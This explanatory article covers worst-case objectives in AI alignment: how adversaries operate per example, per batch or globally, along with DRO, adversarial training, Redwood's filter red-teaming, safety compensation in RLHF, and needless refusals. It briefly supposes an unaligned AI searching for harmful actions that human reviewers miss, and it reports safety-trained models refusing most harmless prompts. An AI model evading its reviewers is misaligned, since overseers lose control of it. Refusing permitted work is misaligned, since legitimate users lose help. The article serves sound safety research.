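# Per-example, per-batch and global adversaries in worst-case alignment objectives

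## What a worst-case objective is and what the adversary may choose

A worst-case objective is a criterion for training or testing an AI system that scores the system under the most damaging conditions in a stated set. Ordinary training uses an average. Engineers compute a loss for each example (a number that grows as the system does worse) and adjust the system until the mean loss is low. A system with a low mean loss can still have rare and serious failures. For example, a chatbot that refuses 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests has an excellent average, but someone may be able to work out how to phrase the request it answers. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has therefore borrowed a method from statistics, operations research and control theory. Researchers imagine an adversary who picks the worst conditions for each system, and look for the system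 that does best under those conditions.

An adversary may pick a new attack for every example, divide a single budget across a batch or a whole dataset, or make one choice that applies to every example. Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on which type of adversary is used.

### The min-max form

The table below lists the problems that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use to move from averages to worst cases in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, their survey of the field. In the table, θ stands for the adjustable parameters of a system, x for an example, L(θ, x) for the loss on that example, and E_P for the average over examples drawn from the probability distribution P.

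| Problem | What training minimises by its choice of θ |
|---|---|
| Average | E_P[L(θ, x)] for one known P |
| Robust | the maximum, over every x in a set U, of L(θ, x) |
| Distributionally robust | the maximum, over every P in a set U, of E_P[L(θ, x)] |

Robust optimisation ignores probabilities and considers only the worst x. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps the average but lets the adversary choose the distribution over which it is taken. Both minimise over θ the maximum over something else. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) describes DRO's inner problem as finding the distribution with the highest expected loss for a fixed θ, and its outer problem as finding the θ for which that highest loss is lowest. "Adversary" is a name for the inner search, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem, and doesn't imply that anyone malicious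 exists.

The order of play matters because the adversary responds to the final system. Some earlier defences trained image classifiers against a set of attacks that stayed fixed during optimisation. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suspect that these defences did poorly because the classifiers overfitted to that set.

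The uncertainty set U (many writers on DRO call it the ambiguity set) contains everything the adversary may choose from. A budget, usually one number, limits how far the adversary may stray from a reference such as the distribution of the training data. This distance is often measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects one distribution while the outcomes follow another. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is about 0.51 (in natural logarithms) if the fair coin produces the tosses and about 0.37 if the biased one does. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a family of divergences that includes KL, with the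 adversary's distribution first and the data's second. Their adversary can give more weight to examples already in the data but cannot add new ones. An adversary can add new examples if the budget instead limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

The budget also determines what the objective guarantees. MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), a set of lecture notes on machine learning, explains that if the test distribution lies inside the set, the expected test loss cannot exceed the worst-case value. The bound does not cover distributions outside the set. With a budget of zero, the set contains only the reference distribution, and the objective is the ordinary average loss. Otherwise, the right budget depends on the source of uncertainty. If the only concern is a small sample, the budget can shrink as data accumulate;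 in Duchi and Namkoong's notation, it falls from ρ to ρ/n for n examples. The budget must stay fixed if the distribution itself is expected to change. Duchi and Namkoong regard the right fixed size as an open question and suggest splitting the data into deliberately dissimilar parts and trying candidate budgets on those.

### What the adversary changes

Worst-case training raises three largely independent questions about the adversary: what it changes, how often it chooses, and whether it chooses before or after seeing the example. Discussions of worst-case training often conflate these questions.

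The most familiar adversary changes inputs, for example by adding a faint disturbance to a photograph or rewording a request to a chatbot. Training on the worst inputs it finds is called adversarial training. A reweighting adversary leaves the examples unchanged but gives high-loss examples more weight in the average.

Understanding an adversary over rewards requires some background on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns situations into actions) to collect more. Nobody has a formula for a helpful and harmless answer, so chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In outline, developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They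 then ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, and it contains errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit them. The usual precaution is to maximise

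E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is a reference policy (often the model as it stood before this last stage), and β is the price of each unit of divergence. KL divergence restrains the policy here, whereas in DRO it restrains the adversary. Worst-case methods come at the same weakness differently. A finite set of human comparisons leaves many reward functions open, and an adversary over rewards picks, from those that remain plausible, one under which the policy does worst.

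An adversary may also change the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action, such as how far a robot slides after braking or what a user writes after a given reply. This idea predates current machine learning. In control engineering, Petersen and colleagues built controllers for the worst dynamics within a KL budget. In economics, Hansen and Sargent studied agents who plan for the worst error in their own model. Duchi and Namkoong present their method as part of this line of work. Rectangularity concerns whether such an adversary may choose independently in each state.

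Adversaries are also used in testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and in collaboration with its developers. In min-max terms, a red team works only on the inner problem, since the model stays fixed while people or other models search for inputs on which it fails. A red team must therefore also choose between finding one attack that works on many requests and finding the best attack for each request.

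### How often it chooses, and what it has seen

Mummadi and colleagues mention a physical example of an adversary that chooses once. Someone puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, and the same pattern appears in every picture the camera takes. An attacker who edits each picture after seeing it has much more freedom.

A per-example adversary's extra freedom comes from seeing each example before it chooses an attack. If it had to choose before the example appeared, its choices would be unrelated to the examples, and on average it would do no better than by repeating the best single attack. A single choice can also be as flexible as a separate choice for each example. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, write the usual attack on an image classifier as one decision, in which the adversary chooses a function φ that turns each example z into an altered example φ(z).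 If the adversary can choose any function that stays within the permitted disturbance, one choice of φ achieves exactly what a fresh choice for each example would. So an adversary is global in a meaningful sense only if its one choice has to treat all examples alike.

Statisticians make a similar distinction in their work on corrupted data. Kuhn and colleagues recount that Huber's model from the 1960s mixes the true distribution with an arbitrary contaminating one, while recent adaptive models let an adversary replace a fraction of the data points after seeing them.

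A short inequality ranks the adversaries. Fix the system, write L(x, a) for the loss on example x under attack a, and let every adversary draw on the same attacks. Then

maxₐ E[L(x, a)] ≤ E[maxₐ L(x, a)] ≤ the largest L(x, a) of all.

The proof starts with any single attack a. Its loss L(x, a) is at most maxₐ L(x, a) on every example, so its average loss is at most the average of those maxima. This bound also holds for the most damaging shared attack. The average of the maxima cannot exceed the largest of them.

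The left-hand side is the loss under the best shared attack, and the middle is the loss under attacks tailored to each example. The two are equal exactly when a single attack reaches the maximum loss on every example, ignoring examples of probability zero. A shared attack that falls short of the maximum on some examples cannot make up the difference on others, because no attack can exceed the maximum on any example.

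The phrase "per-example worst case" can mean either the middle quantity, which averages each example's maximum loss, or the right-hand one, which is the single largest loss, and this causes confusion. The MIT notes add up the maximum loss of each training example, and *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) averages the maxima when it defines worst-case robustness point by point. Classical robust optimisation uses the single largest loss. If the model cannot handle one example in a million, that example barely changes the average of the maxima but determines the largest loss. In adversarial training, "per-example adversary" usually refers to the adversary that produces the average of the maxima.

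Mummadi and colleagues prove the left-hand inequality for image disturbances and extend it in two ways. First, they show that the ordinary average loss lies below the shared-attack loss as long as "no change" is among the permitted attacks. Second, they consider attacks shared by only a few examples, which fall between shared and tailored attacks. They split a batch into "heaps" and let the adversary choose one disturbance per heap. Each time the heap size doubles, the worst-case loss falls or stays the same. Even when the whole batch is one heap, this loss is at least as high as the loss from a universal disturbance, because the adversary can still fit the disturbance to the images in that batch.

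All this assumes that the adversaries choose from the same set of attacks, which is not true when the budget is pooled. The Wasserstein adversary of Mehra and colleagues has a limit on the average squared distance it moves the examples, but no separate limit for each example, so it can leave most of them alone and move a few a long way. Any attack that moves every example by at most ρ also keeps the average squared distance within ρ². If distance is measured in the same way, a pooled adversary with a limit of ρ² is therefore at least as strong as a per-example adversary with a limit of ρ, even though the pooled one acts over the whole dataset.

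### Three prompts and two models

Suppose a red team has three attacks, A, B and C, and tries each on three prompts. The model's losses are as follows.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 7 |

An adversary who must use one attack on all the prompts picks A, and the average loss is 4. An adversary who sees each prompt before choosing an attack uses A on prompt 1, B on prompt 2 and C on prompt 3, which raises the average to 7. The largest loss on any single prompt is 9. There are 27 ways to assign attacks to prompts, and the first adversary can choose only three of them.

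Suppose a second model loses 5 on every prompt under every attack, so it scores 5 by every measure. A developer who uses shared attacks keeps the original model, which scores 4. A developer who uses tailored attacks, where the original scores 7, or the largest loss, where it scores 9, switches to the second model. The developers have the same data and deploy different models only because they chose different adversary levels.

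Now suppose the prompts are split into batches, so that two share an attack and the third gets its own. The original model's loss is then 4.67 if prompts 1 and 2 are paired, 5.67 if prompts 2 and 3 are, and 6.33 if prompts 1 and 3 are. This is lower than the constant model's loss under the first pairing and higher under the other two, so which model does better can depend on which examples happen to share a batch.

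Which measure to use depends on why one assumes the worst. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a forum post, separates several reasons that people tend to merge. One is that something may be optimising against you, such as an unaligned AI looking for a harmful action that ten human reviewers will miss. You are then not safe just because such actions are rare, and blocking only some of the AI's strategies achieves little. A training algorithm, by contrast, is not searching for a dangerous model, so what matters is how common dangerous models are among those it might find, rather than whether any exist. In the table, the largest loss suits an adversary who can choose both the prompt and the attack, while the tailored average suits one who cannot choose the prompt but can adapt the attack to it. The case for using any maximum is weaker when nobody is choosing either.

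The post also gives the cryptographer's reason, that a solution to the pessimistic problem carries over to easier ones. The constant model does still lose only 5 when attacks are shared, but it is no longer the better model.

### Over-conservative and exploitable objectives

An objective is over-conservative when optimizing it sacrifices performance to guard against combinations of events that cannot occur or hardly matter. If the only real attacker must use the same attack on every prompt, like the sticker on the camera, then attack A on prompt 1, B on prompt 2 and C on prompt 3 cannot occur together. Choosing the constant model then means accepting a loss of 5, when the original model's average loss could never have exceeded 4.

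Mummadi and colleagues measured this drawback on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They searched for the smallest shared disturbance that made a classifier wrong on 75% of images. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, its size was 14.9 for an undefended classifier. Training with one disturbance per 64 images raised this to 22.7 without reducing accuracy on clean images, and to 44.1 if that accuracy could drop from 93.25% to 90%. Training with a separate disturbance for each image gave values roughly 5 lower at equal accuracy. The finer adversary was therefore over-conservative against shared attacks, but training with it still gave most of the protection.

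The largest loss is more prone to the fault because a single case can determine the outcome. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the conservatism of classical robust optimisation to the fact that it treats every possibility in the set equally, however unlikely. A whole category of data can have the same effect. Słowik and Bottou describe a source of images from bad cameras, on which the loss stays high whatever one does. Minimising the worst loss then means training for that source alone, which improves performance there slightly and makes it much worse everywhere else.

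An objective can also have the opposite fault of being exploitable, which means that some failures do not raise its value. This can do harm when an attacker at test time has finer choices than the objective's adversary had. A developer who kept the original model because its shared-attack loss was 4 faces a loss of 7 once attackers tailor their attacks. Mummadi and colleagues saw the same thing with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained one version against a separate disturbance for each image and another against disturbances shared by five images, and tuned the two to perform similarly on clean images. The attacker's goal was to make the network output the labels of a different scene.

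| Smallest disturbance found that succeeds | Trained per image | Trained on shared disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Same disturbance for all images | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Separate disturbance for each image | 11 | 5.9 |

Training on shared disturbances nearly doubled the resistance to shared attacks and left the network about half as resistant to tailored ones. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller disturbances, and the two versions trained with different budgets (30 for shared disturbances, 8 for tailored ones). Still, the paper's explanation is plausible. An attacker who sees the picture can erase features such as the edge of a windowsill, whereas a shared pattern can only add structure. Training on shared patterns therefore gives little practice against erasure.

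An objective can also be exploited without an attacker, when training moves a policy's failures to where the objective doesn't measure them. Suppose a model's losses under attacks A, B and C are (9, 1, 2) on prompt 1, (8, 1, 2) on prompt 2 and (4, 0, 2) on prompt 3. Attack A is the worst on every prompt, so the mean loss is 7 whether the attack is shared or tailored to each prompt. If training swaps the losses under A and B on prompt 2, and those under A and C on prompt 3, the result is the original model in the table of prompts. Its shared-attack loss is only 4, but every prompt is as easy to break as before, though prompts 2 and 3 now have different worst attacks. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training selects only for a lower value of the objective. RLHF has the same weakness when a policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates.

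Both faults can come from the contents of the uncertainty set as well as the adversary's level. Słowik and Bottou point out that a classifier trained against very small pixel changes may still fail on larger ones that no person would notice. If the set also includes changes that would trouble a human viewer, those can dominate the training. In their view, DRO shifts the original difficulty into choosing the set and deciding how much loss to tolerate on its hard cases.

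## The case for protecting every example separately

Some failures are so harmful that even one is unacceptable, and a good average does little to rule one out. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving working instructions for a weapon each time someone uses it. Ten million uses then produce ten such answers on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ with p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁷, or about 99.995%. A developer who tried 1,000 queries before release would have a 0.1% chance of seeing the problem.

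### When one failure is too many

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this calculation. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces some unwanted behaviour. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Two models with the same average elicitation probability can still differ in a way that matters. One might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query, while the other always fails on ten queries out of ten million and never on the rest. Anyone who finds one of those ten queries can make the second model fail whenever they want.

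The second pattern is closer to what Jones and colleagues observed, since much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They fitted a curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. The simulated attackers did not learn from the model's refusals, so the forecasts apply to many independent attempts rather than to one determined attacker who adapts.

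In *low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano separates situations where good average performance is enough from those where it isn't. He calls a situation low-stakes if we would care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that actually come up. When the world changes, the system does badly until developers retrain it on the new data, but the total damage stays small.

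His formal version uses three quantities: ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to finish within a constant multiple of ρk√T of what an aligned system would have achieved. Leaving the constant aside, ρ = 1 and k = 100 allow an average shortfall of 0.1 per decision over a million decisions, and of 0.01 over a hundred million. The bound is worthless when ρ is as large as everything at stake, because one decision can then lose it all before anyone retrains. (Low stakes are no guarantee of safety either. Christiano notes that things can deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands.)

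He treats catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem. Developers cannot wait for a dangerous input to arrive and then train on it, so they have to find it beforehand. A per-example adversary is one way to search for it.

Taken literally, the high-stakes argument concerns the largest loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of each example's maximum loss. If losses cannot be negative and this average is zero, then every maximum is zero, except possibly on examples of probability zero. But the two objectives can rank imperfect systems differently, so the argument strongly supports searching for the maximum loss on each example separately, and gives weaker support for averaging the resulting maxima.

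### An attempt at high-stakes reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the idea in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment while keeping good average performance. One language model continued three-sentence story openings, and a smaller model scored each continuation for injury and blocked those above a threshold. A sentence in which a character got hurt stood in for a catastrophe if it got past this filter.

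The team attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it on the attacks that worked. First, contractors hand-wrote injurious passages that the filter scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter still scored as safe. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. Unlike most work on images, the project set no limit on how much an attack could differ from an existing example.

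| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without it | 20 | 44 |
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the attackers' work. It did not measurably change failures on ordinary text, though two misses are too few to rank the filters. Attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that they exploited old weaknesses rather than ones the training had created. But a contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour to break the final filter, and members of the research team, who searched differently, found more blatant failures than the contractors did. The filter is therefore still far from reliable enough for a system that will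 be used ten million times.

Redwood used human attackers partly because it had failed to train a language model to attack. Automated attackers have since become common. *CHASE* (2026) and *PIPETTE* (2026) study defences trained on attacks that other models discovered through reinforcement learning. Automation removes one obstacle that Redwood faced, but the attacks may not cover the failures that matter.

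### Adversarial training step by step

In its standard form, adversarial training gives every example its own budget ε and minimises over θ

(1/n) Σᵢ max L(θ, x̃ᵢ), where each x̃ᵢ may be any input within distance ε of xᵢ.

Each round of training begins with a small batch of examples. With the model's parameters held fixed, the program calculates how a small change in each number of an input would affect the loss on that example. It moves each input in the direction that raises the loss, stopping at the limit ε. Then it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the original labels. The next round attacks the adjusted model, so the attacks change as the defence improves.

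The simplest version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Suppose an input has two numbers, and each may change by at most 0.1. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 with the first number and falls at a rate of 3 with the second, the method adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second. This raises the loss by about 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Stronger versions take many smaller steps and recalculate the rates after each one.

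None of these versions is guaranteed to find the true maximum. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units, a common component, so no efficient general method is known. The training loss can therefore understate the real worst case, even within the permitted distance.

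Language adds a further difficulty because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Some methods search for new wordings. Others shift the vectors that represent the text inside the model, which makes the search much easier but can produce attacks that don't correspond to any actual sentence.

### Separate budgets and shared budgets

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka prove that adversarial training is a special case of DRO with a Wasserstein budget, even though it appears to involve no probability distribution.

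The Wasserstein distance of order p measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. It is the pth root of the average of each movement's length raised to the power p, for whichever set of movements makes this value smallest. Long movements count for more as p grows, and at infinite order only the longest one matters.

As with the average squared distance, moving every input by at most ε keeps the new distribution within the budget at every order. The DRO adversary is therefore at least as strong as the per-example one. At infinite order the two are equally strong, because the DRO adversary cannot move any input farther than ε, so the loss it causes on each example cannot exceed the maximum that the per-example adversary reaches.

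With a finite order p, the n examples share a budget, (1/n) Σ dᵢᵖ ≤ εᵖ, where dᵢ is how far example i moves. (The worst distribution may also split one example in two, but this effect shrinks as n grows.) An adversary can move one example by up to n^(1/p) · ε if it leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and ε = 0.1. An input's loss rises at a constant rate as it moves, by 1 per unit for 99 of the inputs and by 5 per unit for the other.

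| Order | What may not exceed 0.1 | Farthest that one input can move | Largest rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the mean movement | 10 | 0.500 |
| 2 | the root-mean-square movement | 1 | 0.111 |
| Infinite | every movement | 0.1 | 0.104 |

At order 1, the adversary can move each input by 0.1 or a single input by 10, and here it does best by moving only the sensitive input by the full 10. At order 2, it does best by moving that input by 0.45 and the others by 0.09.

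The per-example adversary is the weakest of the three, but there are good reasons to prefer it. The budget often marks how far an input can change before its correct answer changes too. A photograph of a cat changed by 0.1 still shows a cat, but one changed by 10 may show anything, and training may then penalize the model for abandoning a label that is no longer correct. A shared budget also makes little sense when the attackers are unconnected, since one user rewording a request to a chatbot does not limit how much another user can reword theirs.

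A shared budget does have an advantage over separate budgets, because it can give a guarantee for new examples. Adversarial training protects the neighbourhoods of the training examples, and new examples may lie elsewhere. Staib and Jegelka point out that if the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training data, DRO with a budget of ε₁ + ε₂ bounds the average loss when an attacker moves every new example by up to ε₂. The ε₁ covers the difference between the training data and the true distribution, leaving ε₂ for the attack.

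Staib and Jegelka trained classifiers of handwritten digits against several adversaries and then attacked each test image separately. The simpler method, training with a repeated-step attack on each image, gave a lower error than the order-2 methods and the lowest overall. They suggest that the DRO search may have stopped short of the best solution, or that the DRO model may have given up some protection against separate attacks to resist a stronger adversary. If the second explanation is right, sharing the budget would have made the model over-conservative.

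Sinha and colleagues replace the limit on movement with a price. Their method minimises the average over the data of

φ(x) = max over x̃ of [L(θ, x̃) − γ · c(x̃, x)],

where c is the cost of moving x to x̃ (typically the squared distance) and γ is the price per unit of cost. Any movement is possible, but the adversary makes only those that raise the loss by more than they cost. A high price gives a timid adversary and a low price a bold one.

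This form links separate and shared budgets. By a duality theorem, the worst-case loss under a shared budget ρ equals the minimum, over all multipliers γ ≥ 0, of γρ plus the average of φ. A pooled problem thus splits into one problem per example, connected only by the shared γ. In the example with 100 inputs, an input whose loss rises at rate s moves by s/(2γ) when the penalty is γ times the squared distance. With γ at about 5.57, this reproduces the order-2 solution exactly.

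The penalty γ also makes the search tractable. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which small uphill steps will find. Sinha and colleagues can then certify an upper limit on the worst-case loss, and training takes five to ten times as long as usual. But a high penalty means a small perturbation budget, so they promise efficient training only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. Staib and Jegelka also complain that no formula gives the penalty needed for the level of robustness a developer wants.

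### Safety compensation

Averages can hide failures even without an adversary. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which assigns positive costs to harmful responses. The aim is for every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible responses, so the paper limits the average cost instead.

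Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose that a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, and that the constraint requires an average cost of at most zero. The second response is unsafe, but the first offsets it, so the average is −2.5 and the model satisfies the constraint. Lowering the limit to −2 would still not catch the unsafe response.

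The remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, which extra caution on the first prompt cannot reduce. Training then maximises helpfulness minus λ times the average rectified cost, with the usual KL penalty.

The change amounts to replacing an adversary that sets one penalty weight for all responses with one that sets a separate weight for each. Each weight lies between 0 and λ, and training multiplies it by the cost. With a single weight, the adversary's best choice is 0, because any positive weight would multiply an average cost of −2.5 and reward the model. With separate weights, it chooses 0 for the safe response and λ for the unsafe one. The average penalty is then 2.5λ, which equals Peng and colleagues' term.

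If λ can grow without limit, any policy with a positive average violation gets an infinite penalty, and the problem is equivalent to the strict rule that Dai and colleagues started from. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap λ to keep training stable, so the model can still accept some harm in exchange for helpfulness. The model learns only to be more helpful from the safe responses in each batch, and it learns to balance helpfulness against harm from the unsafe ones.

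The experiments compared the two constraints on two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The cost model evaluated responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o evaluated responses to a second, mostly different set.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
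| Average constraint | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Rectified penalty | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, initial | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Average constraint | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Rectified penalty | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The fifth row shows compensation clearly. The average cost is well below zero, but nearly a quarter of the responses are unsafe by the same cost model. Peng and colleagues also counted unsafe responses during Alpaca-7B's training. In the last steps, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with only a few under the rectified penalty.

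These results make a good case against the average constraint, and helpfulness did not suffer. They are weaker evidence of safety on every prompt. The same cost model supplied the training signal and the first set of judgements, and GPT-4o still rated more than a quarter of the rectified models' responses unsafe. The penalty is itself an average of violations, so one response with a cost of 5 counts as much as five with a cost of 1. The method stops safe responses to some prompts from offsetting unsafe responses to others, but the prompts were fixed in advance and nobody searched for worse ones, so the results do not show that it would resist an attacker.

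Greater statistical confidence in a model's average cost does not protect individual examples either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) test each trained model on fresh prompts and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. Otherwise the procedure returns no model. If half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half +5, the average is −2.5, and more test data will only make the developer surer that the model passes.

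### Lost performance and needless refusals

The oldest objection to per-example protection is that it makes models perform worse on ordinary inputs. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that putting more weight on robustness raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images but lowered it on clean ones, for both networks he tried.

Recent measurements on language models show the same loss of ability, though its size varies widely between methods. *PIPETTE* studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Before adversarial training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of 97 harmless tasks in the AgentDojo test suite. Afterwards it completed between 49.48% and 60.82%, depending on the attacks and the training method. The completion rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 40.21% to between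 15.46% and 29.90%. In all four comparisons, reinforcement learning preserved more ability than supervised training on fixed answers, so part of the loss comes from the training method rather than the adversary.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Adversarial training on the internal representations of Llama 2, an older model, stopped nearly all attacks but cut the model's score on school mathematics problems by 68%. The trained model also refused 99.6% of harmless prompts written to look harmful. The paper's own method, which trains on personality traits instead of harmful examples, preserved the model's abilities, but the model still refused 97.3% of those prompts.

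Refusal is the easiest way to satisfy a safety rule on every prompt, because a model that answers nothing never gives a harmful answer. The Redwood filter blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, but this did little damage because the story generator could try another sentence, and human raters found the surviving text about as good as before. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user gets no replacement answer. If a filter with that error rate screened the ten million uses in the opening example, it would block about 2.5 million harmless requests to prevent ten failures. Even if it caught all ten, a failure would have to be about 250,000 times as bad as a refusal to justify the filter. That may well be true of instructions that could kill thousands of people, but it is not true of a rude reply.

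The refusals also reflect the attacks used in training. The defended model in *CHASE* answered more than 60% of harmless prompts in factual categories but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, private details of fictional characters, or games and stories. Attackers often use fictional framings, and the paper presents these refusals as an acceptable trade-off for the protection. But the model has learned to refuse a style of request, which is a poor substitute for recognising harm and affects legitimate users such as people writing novels.

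The rate of needless refusals that comes with robustness isn't fixed, though. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Needless refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. This comparison shows that frequent refusal is not evidence of robustness, but because the models were trained differently, it cannot show what would happen if one of them became stricter.

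*AdvChain* (2025) is more direct counter-evidence. It trains reasoning models on examples in which a chain of thought goes astray and then corrects itself, including chains that drift towards a needless refusal. The resulting models refused fewer harmless prompts than models given conventional safety training, and their scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by at most two percentage points. Per-example protection seems to have much smaller side effects when the training data include over-caution among the mistakes to be corrected.

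### Attacks outside the uncertainty set

Protecting every example separately covers only the changes that the developer thought to include. For images, a limit on pixel changes has a clear meaning. Sentences have no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

According to *PIPETTE*, neither a higher attack success rate in training nor a larger set of attacks guarantees a more robust model in use, probably because the attacks cover too few distinct strategies. Training on many variations of one strategy can teach a model very little about other strategies, even if every variation succeeds against the undefended model. Reweighting the examples does not solve this problem either, as *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges of its own method, which gives more weight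 to the attacks with the highest losses.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) separates two sources of error. The search around a given prompt may miss the worst variation, or the training set may lack the prompt altogether. Standard adversarial training addresses only the first, and the paper argues that its loss on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor estimate of the risk on the prompts people send. It proposes using a second language model to write many more prompts, then running the adversarial search around each one. Coverage then depends on which prompts the second model produces, much as Redwood's coverage depended on the habits of its contractors.

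## The case for reweighting examples across a dataset or batch

A model can do worse after release because the mix of inputs changes, even if no input becomes harder. Suppose that 2% of the questions in a chatbot's training data are medical, and that its average loss is 6 on those and 1 on the rest, for an overall average of 1.1. If a hospital then adopts the chatbot and medical questions rise to 20% of the total, the overall average rises to 2. Per-example adversarial training does little to prepare a model for this, because it alters individual examples without changing their proportions.

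A reweighting adversary changes only the proportions of cases, and the argument for giving it a single budget is that a deployment has only one mix. The shares must add up to 100%, so more medical questions mean a smaller share for everything else, and separate budgets for each example would make no sense. The hospital's shift from 2% to 20% medical questions has a KL divergence of 0.2 ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.98), or about 0.30. An adversary with a budget of 0.30 can make this shift or choose another mix within the budget on which the model does worse. The developer has to decide how large a shift to prepare for, but doesn't have to guess which cases will become common.

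### The worst mix under a KL budget

Given n examples with losses L₁, …, Lₙ, the adversary chooses nonnegative weights q₁, …, qₙ that sum to 1. It maximizes the weighted loss Σ qᵢLᵢ while keeping the weights' divergence from equal weights, Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ), at or below ε.

As with the Wasserstein budget, it helps to replace the limit with a price λ per unit of divergence. The adversary then maximises

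Σ qᵢLᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ).

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another cannot raise this total, so Lᵢ − λ ln(nqᵢ) must be the same for every example. Solving for the weights gives

qᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/λ),

and the value that all the examples share is λ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(Lᵢ/λ)], a log-sum-exp of the losses.

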